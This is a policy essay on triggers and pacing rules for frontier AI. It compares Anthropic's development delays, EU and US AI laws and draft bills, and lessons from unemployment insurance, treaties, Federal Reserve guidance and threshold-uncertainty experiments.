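The 14-day wait is a fixed rule because it applies whether or not tests show any danger. It requires no forecast or capability threshold, although someone still has to decide whether a model advances the frontier. Its effect is probably small. If Anthropic produced such a model every 75 days, its capabilities researchers would have to use the previous one for about a fifth of the time. Time horizons have recently grown tenfold a year, which is about 9% every 14 days. The wait could still be useful if it gives safety staff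 time to find a serious problem before a model starts helping to build its successor.

The six-week delay may also slow progress by less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 6% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which probably explains part of the difference. The estimate covers only lost time, not any improvement in security or alignment that Anthropic makes during the six weeks.

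These events partly contradict the pessimism behind version 3.0. Two leading rivals slowed parts of their work within weeks of each other, and their leaders called for the industry to pace itself. But neither company stopped development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable and wants legislation to govern the pace.

Discretion let the companies respond to problems that their thresholds did not cover, but outsiders could not predict when the companies would slow down or for how long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has begun work on part of this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace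 Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October Roadmap includes a policy framework for the speed of AI development as well as the release of dangerous models.

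## Triggers in AI law and legislative proposals

Companies can rewrite their own policies, so predictable pacing would probably require legislation. Several AI laws already contain numerical thresholds, and executives and legislators proposed more in 2026. Most existing thresholds only determine which companies have to test their models and report on them. The laws rarely require a specific government response if the tests find something dangerous.

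### Four legal devices

People use the word "trigger" for four legal devices that do different things.

| Device | How it works | What must still happen before the public is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | A developer that crosses a line comes under a duty | The developer has to carry out the duty, which may only be to report |
| Power to amend | An official body can move the line without a new law | The body has to notice that the line is outdated and decide to move it |
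| Scheduled review or expiry | Officials must reconsider a rule by a set date, or the rule lapses | Someone has to act on the review or replace the lapsed rule |
| Automatic response | A set measure begins when a monitored quantity reaches a set value | Someone has to take the measurement |

The Extended Benefits programme in American unemployment insurance has an automatic trigger, so no official has to judge whether the economy is bad enough to extend payments. The programme starts in a state when the share of insured workers claiming benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years. Unemployed people there can then receive up to 13 more weeks of payments.

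Only an automatic response works like a trigger in a full adaptive plan. The other devices can support one, for example by correcting an outdated signpost. But if a law contains only those devices, evidence of danger can accumulate for years without the law reducing that danger.

### What the current laws require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute as posing one.

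The Act also requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. This is much faster than passing a new law. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes that.

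If the Commission evaluates a model and has serious concerns, it may ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. The word "may" makes the request optional, so the Commission could lawfully do nothing after an alarming test result.

National authorities have a stricter duty for AI systems, meaning products that use AI for a particular purpose. An authority must investigate if it has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk. If it finds that the system breaks the rules, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. It must also require measures if a system follows the rules but is still dangerous. These duties are the closest the Act comes to a compulsory government response, but they depend on an official's finding about one product. They don't commit anyone to act when models in general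 reach a certain level of ability.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, describes it as the first in the United States to set safety and transparency requirements for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that includes their capability thresholds, and the state can fine them for breaking it. They choose the thresholds and responses themselves, and can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law makes an if-then commitment enforceable while it is in the framework, but a company can replace it with a weaker one, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

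| Device | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for large companies |
| Power to amend | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None; the legislature has to pass a new law |
| Scheduled review | A report on the whole Act every four years from 2029 | Annual recommendations on the definitions from 2027 |
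| Automatic restriction of a dangerous model | None | None |

California's threshold would take a long time to correct. State officials must make their first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and ordinary Californian laws take effect in the January after they pass. A change recommended on that date would therefore normally take effect in 2028. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about tenfold in the meantime.

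New York came closer to a rule based on danger. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and made the law more like California's. Once the law takes effect in January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Even the original ban would have put the duty on the developer and let the state decide whether to sue.

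Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) groups with the California and New York laws. The EU's rules for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all create duties for developers, but none of the three requires a government to restrict a model once it reaches a stated level of danger.

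### The EU's conditional start date

The European Commission once proposed that the AI Act's high-risk rules start when a condition was met. These rules cover AI that affects important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Companies would mostly show that they comply by following technical standards. The European standards bodies were supposed to deliver these standards by April 2025 but fell far behind, so companies faced duties without an agreed way to meet them.

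In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, that the rules start only after it confirms that standards or other adequate support are available.

| | Uses such as hiring and lending | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | Six months after confirmation, or 2 December 2027 if that is earlier | Twelve months after confirmation, or 2 August 2028 if that is earlier |
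| Amendment in force since 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and the Council removed the condition and kept the latest possible start dates, mainly so that companies and authorities would know when the rules would apply. Under the Commission's version, a company could have had only six months' notice, and nobody could have known in advance when the six months would begin.

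The lawmakers gave up little by doing this. If the Commission had confirmed at the end of 2026 that the standards were ready, the rules on hiring would have started about five months earlier than they now will. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference. The condition also had a weakness as a signpost, because experts from the companies that must follow the standards help write them, and an industry that wanted more time could have slowed the work.

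But a fixed date in a statute gives certainty only if people believe the legislature will keep it. The original date was also fixed, and the amendment that postponed it came into force only six days before that date. Companies that had prepared on time bore costs that their slower competitors avoided. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same pressure to postpone in 2027.

The case is weaker evidence about triggers based on danger, because the Commission's condition concerned whether companies could comply. It suggests rules that start automatically need a minimum notice period. Such a period would be easy to grant for hiring software, but for safeguards against biological weapons it would add directly to the lead time.

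### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June, proposed duties for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as meeting these thresholds.

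The framework has several adaptive features. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year and might eventually replace the compute figure with a measure of capability. Developers would publish risk reports every six months, or more often if progress accelerated, and an outside evaluator would review each one. If the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, the agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

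Anthropic offers several ways to restrain the agency. One is to require it to go to court, with emergency orders that lapse after a set period unless a judge upholds them. The agency could then respond quickly, and an order based on a false alarm would not last long. Like the Commission, however, the agency could choose not to respond at all.

A confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress leaked in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have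 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

Hashim explains that the department would next need to ask a federal court for an order and make its own detailed case. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, while states would lose much of their power over frontier AI.

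Under the bill, the only automatic result of crossing the danger level would be a report. The word "imminent" also sets the trigger very late. That might be good enough for an unreleased model on a company's own servers, if the evaluators finish before release and the court acts within days, but not for a model that people have already downloaded.

Hashim compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluations and override some state laws, but the FRONTIER Act would also set standards for the evaluators. Hashim prefers Anthropic's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research, however. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

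Anthropic had also announced a "regulatory ladder" in February. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* describes it as guidance on how governments should regulate AI at different levels of capability. A complete ladder would resemble a pathways map, with a stated capability at which each set of rules replaces the previous one. The duties in the June framework have only one level. In that framework, Anthropic suggests that policymakers could begin with lighter enforcement and reconsider as models improve, but it does not say what level of capability should lead them to reconsider.

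### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November outline went further than the leaked bill. The table lists its five principles, based on the quotations in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the summary in Parekh (2026), *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

| Principle | What the law would do | Kind of device |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess every new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally | Coverage threshold |
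| Testing and auditing | Have agencies or licensed evaluators test models, and let the government block releases, internal use or training | Coverage threshold with a discretionary response |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have | Coverage threshold |
| Speed limit | Impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help to improve future frontier models | Automatic response, with a power to lengthen it |
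| Pacing the frontier | Have an agency block models that reach capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Trigger, with its values left open |

The wait is the only one of the five that would restrain a developer without an official decision each time. It requires no proof of danger, so it would still apply even if tests for biological or cyber risks were poor. A qualified agency could make it much longer. Someone would still have to decide which models have "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company might try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

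Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 75 days. With a 90-day wait, its researchers could never use the newest model to improve the next one, and with a 60-day wait they could use it for only the last 15 days of each cycle. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is much less restrictive.

Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumed that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait.

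Amodei and Lifland disagree more sharply about the fifth principle. In September, Amodei considered either limiting companies' compute for capabilities research or blocking models that cross capability thresholds without adequate safety. According to Parekh, he now prefers blocking models because it rewards companies for making them safer. Lifland prefers the compute limit. A cap on research compute is easier to define than "adequate safety", and officials could apply it before anyone agrees on how to measure safety. But it would slow careful companies as much as careless ones. The better choice depends on how soon regulators will have tests they can trust, and the current disputes over Anthropic's thresholds suggest that may take some time.

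### Altman and Brockman's evolving limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

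*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the common measure and think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They do not say where to set that threshold, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

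Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, because it includes a power to move the thresholds but does not specify who would hold it, and companies under commercial pressure would have a strong interest in moving them upwards. The criticism is too harsh on the monitoring condition, though, which could become a real constraint if someone wrote a test for it.

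### Support for displaced workers

Automatic responses may suit economic policy better than policy on catastrophic risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's June proposals for workers included wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net, but left funding and implementation for later. Quartz (2026) adds that the company wants Congress and the states to overhaul unemployment insurance before AI disrupts the labour market. A legislature could attach any of these measures to a trigger.

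A false alarm does relatively little harm here, because if unemployment rises in an ordinary recession, the extra money still goes to people who have lost their jobs. Officials would not need to prove that AI had caused a particular layoff, which could take years. A late payment does harm, but the government can partly make up for it afterwards.

Extended Benefits also shows how the wrong formula can switch off a trigger while the problem continues. Suppose AI raises the share of insured workers claiming benefits in a state from 3% to 6%, and the share stays there. In the first year, 6% is twice the average of the previous two years, so the extra payments start. In the second year, the average is 4.5%, and 6% is still 133% of that, so the payments continue. In the third year, the average is 6%, the ratio falls to 100%, and the payments stop even though just as many people are out of work.

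Congress met this problem after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 it let states compare unemployment with the previous three years instead of two. This only postpones the cut-off. If AI displaces workers permanently, the law would need a fixed baseline or a trigger based on the level of unemployment alone. It would also need another signpost for freelancers and for graduates who never find a first job, because the figures for insured workers do not include them.

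### Conditional treaties

A national trigger can put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals have none. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) therefore proposes a conditional treaty. Developers would face strict oversight if they used more than a set amount of training compute, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if audits found the risks unacceptable. Compute would thus determine whom the treaty covers, but a pause would depend on the institutes' judgement. Countries would have to trust one another's inspectors enough to accept a costly pause on their advice.

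Older treaties include truly automatic responses. In the London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States limited the guns on new battleships to a calibre of 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy, both signatories of an earlier naval treaty, failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the trigger took effect and loosened the restriction. The clauses that let AI companies relax their safeguards when rivals are careless have the same structure.

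The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is more encouraging. It gives its members a power to amend, supported by scheduled reviews. Members assess the science at least every four years, and a large majority can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, even for members that voted against the change. It helped that only a limited number of companies made the chemicals and could develop substitutes. AI developers have no comparable substitute for more capable models.

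Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much depends on such an agreement. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. The two countries could use the hotline to warn each other, but it would not commit either to a response. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown may be necessary, far longer than the American lead over China, so he would pause AI research at once, without waiting for a trigger, and try to negotiate. His plan does include a trigger for ending the pause. He would resume research only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race ahead, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

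### The opponents' case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests, for example by making it hard for new competitors to enter. Sacks had told CBS News in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approvals.

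Liability has an advantage over triggers because nobody has to define a dangerous capability in advance. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. But a company worth $100 billion would bear at most a tenth of the loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability, and would not let compliance with a safety law protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on this.

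The charge of capture is partly right. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and Hashim quotes a legal expert's warning that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits. Capability thresholds could also favour the leaders, because a company that reaches a threshold early, when the tests are crude, may have an easier time than a rival that reaches it a year later. The June framework addresses this by requiring the agency to hold models of equal capability to the same standards. Its revenue and spending limits also exempt small developers, which weakens the claim that Anthropic is trying to keep them out.

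Critics who want stronger regulation share the suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is necessary but also opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between AI evaluators and bank examiners, because banks listen to examiners when serious government penalties back them up. This criticism applied more strongly to the September essay than to the November outline, in which the government could block training.

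Federal law could also remove protections that states have already adopted. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei now argues a federal bill should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling". A federal floor would help an adaptive plan because states could still act if Congress set its threshold too high or was slow to change it. However, developers might have to follow several sets of thresholds at once.

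### How much evidence to demand first

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about AI, though he also said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. Around the same time, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers called for an AI policy blueprint "that maps different conditions that may arise in society" to possible responses. The conditions could be particular model capabilities or harms that had already occurred.

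Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. It argued that people who are sincere about evidence-based policy should name the evidence that would change their minds, and that those who don't may simply be trying to prevent regulation. It also warned that legislators might act too late if they waited for a model to cross a dangerous threshold and then needed another 24 months to pass a law. Transformer recommended requiring companies to adopt commitments and keep them, without yet specifying their content in law, because too little was known about which capabilities to test for. California took roughly this approach in SB 53.

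Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave a fuller reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used similar language to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues propose that governments begin with laws that produce evidence, such as duties to test, document and report. A 2025 proposal from the Carnegie Endowment likewise describes reducing uncertainty as one of the main tasks of frontier regulation, and perhaps the main one for now.

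Both sides want better evidence and a plan for using it, but they disagree mainly about what should happen while the evidence is unclear. As with Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A blueprint therefore needs a rule for inconclusive results as well as a list of conditions, because otherwise opponents of regulation can accept the plan and then dispute every test.

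Evidence-gathering laws can also become a substitute for action. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had so far focused on measures that would "preserve optionality" and prepare for a fast reaction, such as transparency laws, export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. He now considers these measures insufficient.

### Planned adaptation in older regulation

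McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for adaptive rules in American environmental, health and safety policy. They counted a programme as planned adaptation only if it both revised its rules in response to new knowledge and took steps to produce that knowledge. They found few programmes that met both conditions.

Air quality is one of the best examples. Since 1980 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main standards at least every five years. The table shows its decisions on airborne particles.

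| Year | Decision on particles | Years since the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | First standard, for particles of all sizes | |
| 1987 | Switched to particles small enough to reach the lungs | 16 |
| 1997 | Added limits for much finer particles | 10 |
| 2006 | Tightened the daily limit for fine particles | 9 |
| 2012 | Tightened the annual limit from 15 to 12 micrograms per cubic metre | 6 |
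| 2020 | Kept the existing limits | 8 |
| 2024 | Tightened the annual limit to 9 micrograms | 4 |

The agency clearly learned, changing what it measured as scientists discovered that finer particles were more dangerous and tightening the limits several times. When critics attacked the evidence behind the 1997 decision, Congress funded more research, and an independent team reanalysed the most important studies and confirmed their main findings.

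But the agency repeatedly missed its five-year deadline, and it finished the 1997 review only after the American Lung Association sued. It made only one decision within five years, when it reopened the previous decision under a new president. In November 2025, under another administration, the agency asked a court to strike down the new decision. Reviews about every eight years can still improve air quality, but they would be almost useless for AI at its recent pace of progress.

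Aviation safety separates investigators from regulators. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, and the transport department must answer each one within 90 days. The department may refuse a recommendation, but must do so in writing. An AI law could similarly require an agency to respond publicly within a set time whenever an independent evaluator reports that a model has crossed a threshold. This would be weaker than an automatic restriction, but officials would have to explain any decision to ignore a warning. Aviation safety depends on learning from accidents, so the approach would be less useful for preventing a first catastrophe.

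*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) makes the broader case for such methods, from climate policy to AI. It draws on earlier work by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who described regulation as a technology with its own benefits and risks. The paper recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies because regulators know little at first and the technologies keep changing. Periodic reviews let regulators correct early mistakes.

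For extreme risks, the same paper recommends first specifying the worst outcomes and then using scenarios to prepare for them. It treats separately the problem that companies and users are likely to react to rules, sometimes by getting round them. Regulators should therefore prepare to cope with harms they fail to prevent. For biological weapons, that would mean investing in disease surveillance and vaccines even if every frontier developer were subject to a well-designed trigger.

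## Why a planned response may not be carried out

A trigger can fire in time and still achieve nothing because the people who promised to respond decide not to. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026 is the best-known case in AI. People sometimes back out because they have learned that the response would be a mistake. They may also back out without learning anything new, because the best response to promise is not always the best one to carry out when the time comes.

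### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain where the government would prefer nobody to live. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build the houses, and the government later builds the dams and levees. The government acts sensibly at each moment, yet the result is worse than if it could have ruled out this protection from the start.

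Kydland and Prescott express the problem with two periods. Social welfare S depends on people's choices x₁ and x₂ and on the government's policies π₁ and π₂. By the second period x₁ is fixed, so a government that does what is best at that moment chooses π₂ to satisfy:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

But people chose x₁ by predicting π₂. The best plan therefore has to add another term to the left-hand side:

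(∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first bracket measures how far people's earlier choices depend on the policy they expect, and the second measures how much those choices matter. If either is zero, the government can safely decide when the time comes. A sea-level trigger comes close to this case, although people who build behind the dikes react to the policy they expect. AI developers, investors and rival governments also react to expected policy.

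Kydland and Prescott conclude that policymakers should follow rules instead of choosing the best action each time, even if they are far-sighted and want what the public wants. A rule can still respond to events. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* defines a rules framework as one in which policy follows a plan specified beforehand, and a trigger with a prepared response fits that definition.

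### A promise to stop at a threshold

Suppose a developer promises to stop improving its models at a capability threshold until it has adequate safeguards. In this invented example, the promise is worth 30 to the developer if others believe it. Stopping would cost the developer 50 but spare it 15 in expected harm, for a net cost of 35. There is a 40% chance that its models will reach the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

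1. The company compares the 30 it gains from the promise with an expected cost of 14, which is 40% of 35. It makes the promise sincerely.
2. Others act on it. Rivals hold back, legislators put off a stricter law, and the company collects the 30.
3. The models reach the threshold. The company already has the 30, and stopping would now cost it 35, so it carries on.
4. Rivals and legislators who can foresee the third step do not believe the promise in the first place. The company never receives the 30, and nobody holds back.

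The company can also make its promise harder to keep by raising the cost of stopping. If managers expect to relax the threshold, they may sign contracts and build data centres that depend on the next model, much as people build houses on the flood plain.

A company is less likely to break a promise to install safeguards, such as Anthropic's filters, than a promise to stop, because preparing the safeguards in advance makes the promise easier to keep. Preparation makes stopping easier only if the company also prepares to do without the income.

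Concern for its reputation may lead the company to keep its promise if the trust it would otherwise lose is worth more than 35 to it. This works best for small, repeated promises and worst at the highest thresholds, where the company gains most from continuing and may expect to make few later promises that depend on trust.

### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Whether several parties hold back together depends a lot on how precisely they know where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

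Players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. They then bought their chips. In some versions, a spinning wheel then determined the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both.

| What was uncertain | Average proposal for the group | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
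| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Location of the threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed more than players who knew it, but contributed about half as much. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of players gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when everything was certain.

The incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, a player who withholds five expensive chips saves €4.75 but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for the chip and gets back €0.20, of which €0.15 comes from the lower risk and €0.05 from the chip's return. The ten players together gain €2 from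 the same chip, so the group does best if everyone buys, but each player does better by leaving the buying to others.

By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges both narrower and wider than this.

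| Possible threshold | Groups that bought enough to be certain of safety | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, which means the two papers are not fully independent. Even so, the results change sharply between the second and third rows. The other six groups in the second row also had at least a 30% chance of safety, while every group in the third row was certain to fail.

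AI developers may learn more as they approach a danger, whereas the uncertainty in these games never changed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six a ten-round game with an average threshold of $120. Ninety per cent of groups contributed that much when they knew the threshold, and 30% did when it could be anything from $0 to $240. When a surprise warning halfway through narrowed that range, 40% did if the new range was $84–156 and 70% if it was $108–132. With only ten groups for each version, the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance, though the more precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half.

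A warning is harder to act on when it reveals that more must be done than expected. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, 750 people played a similar game in groups of five. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was probably around 150 tokens instead of 100. They gave much more, but only 28% to 36% of these groups reached 150. Even among groups that knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150, only 64% succeeded, because reaching it took three-quarters of the group's money.

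Companies and states know far less about where AI capabilities become dangerous than the students knew about their threshold. Even METR's estimates of a single model's capability are very uncertain, and they do not show how capable a dangerous model would be. Agreeing on a number does not solve this problem. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that when countries fear a known threshold, the danger of crossing it is enough to make them keep their agreement. A developer faces no such danger merely from passing 10²⁶ operations. Governments agreed in 2009 to keep global warming below 2°C, but then pledged emissions cuts that were almost certain to miss the target.

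The game differs from AI development in ways that could make cooperation either more or less likely to prevent a catastrophe. A handful of leading AI developers deal with one another repeatedly, and a company that expected to bear a much larger loss would still have a reason to cooperate under greater uncertainty. If the players had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, they would have had a reason to cooperate even with the widest range in the experiment. But contributions in the game add up, so one generous player can make up for a stingy one. If a single careless developer can cause the catastrophe, extra caution by the others does not make up for it.

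### The Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold

The US Federal Reserve tried a public trigger after the financial crisis. In December 2012 it said it expected to keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5% and two conditions on inflation were met (Federal Reserve, 2012). It had previously given a date, mid-2015. Ben Bernanke, its chairman at the time, called the thresholds an "automatic stabilizer", according to Treasury & Risk's *Bernanke Wields New Tools* (2012). If the economy weakened, investors would expect a later rate rise without any new announcement.

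Unemployment fell faster than expected. The Federal Reserve's *Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2012) forecast a rate of 6.0% to 6.8% for late 2015, but it had already fallen to 7% by November 2013. This was partly because people gave up looking for work, so the signpost improved faster than the labour market it was meant to represent. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013), Bernanke stressed that the numbers were "thresholds, not triggers" and said interest rates would probably stay low well after unemployment fell below 6.5%.

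In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, the Federal Reserve dropped its 6.5% unemployment threshold. Bernanke's successor, Janet Yellen, explained that the public now needed to know what would happen beyond the threshold, and that this depended on many indicators (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference*, 2014). Unemployment fell below 6.5% the following month. The bank did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5.0% (Calculated Risk, *FOMC Projections and Press Conference*, 2015).

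The bank had promised only not to raise rates too early, and it kept that promise. An automatic rise at 6.5% unemployment would have come about 20 months sooner, while inflation was below target and many people still needed work, so discretion probably did some good, but it also had a drawback. Committee member Narayana Kocherlakota voted against removing the numerical guidance. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014), he argued that the guidance had been highly effective and that removing it created uncertainty that slowed the economy.

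*Threshold-based forward guidance* (Boneva, Harrison and Waldron, 2018) finds, in an economic model, that tying this type of promise to a threshold limits time inconsistency. A central bank that promises low interest rates until a fixed date will want to break its word if the economy recovers early, but a promise tied to unemployment ends by itself once unemployment falls to the threshold. However, the bank has to explain how to interpret the threshold as well as state its value. Similarly, an AI pause that ends when safeguards pass a stated test should be easier to keep than one of fixed length, provided that everyone knows what happens after the test.

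### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank made a much firmer commitment in 2017, when it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. Investors earned high interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, they would lose some or all of their money and the bank would use it to help poor countries. Nobody could back out once the conditions were met, because the bank already held the money.

For Ebola, the bonds would pay only if there were at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but almost all of them died there, so the bonds paid nothing. A separate cash fund did help. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, criticised the bonds' design in *Nature* in 2019.

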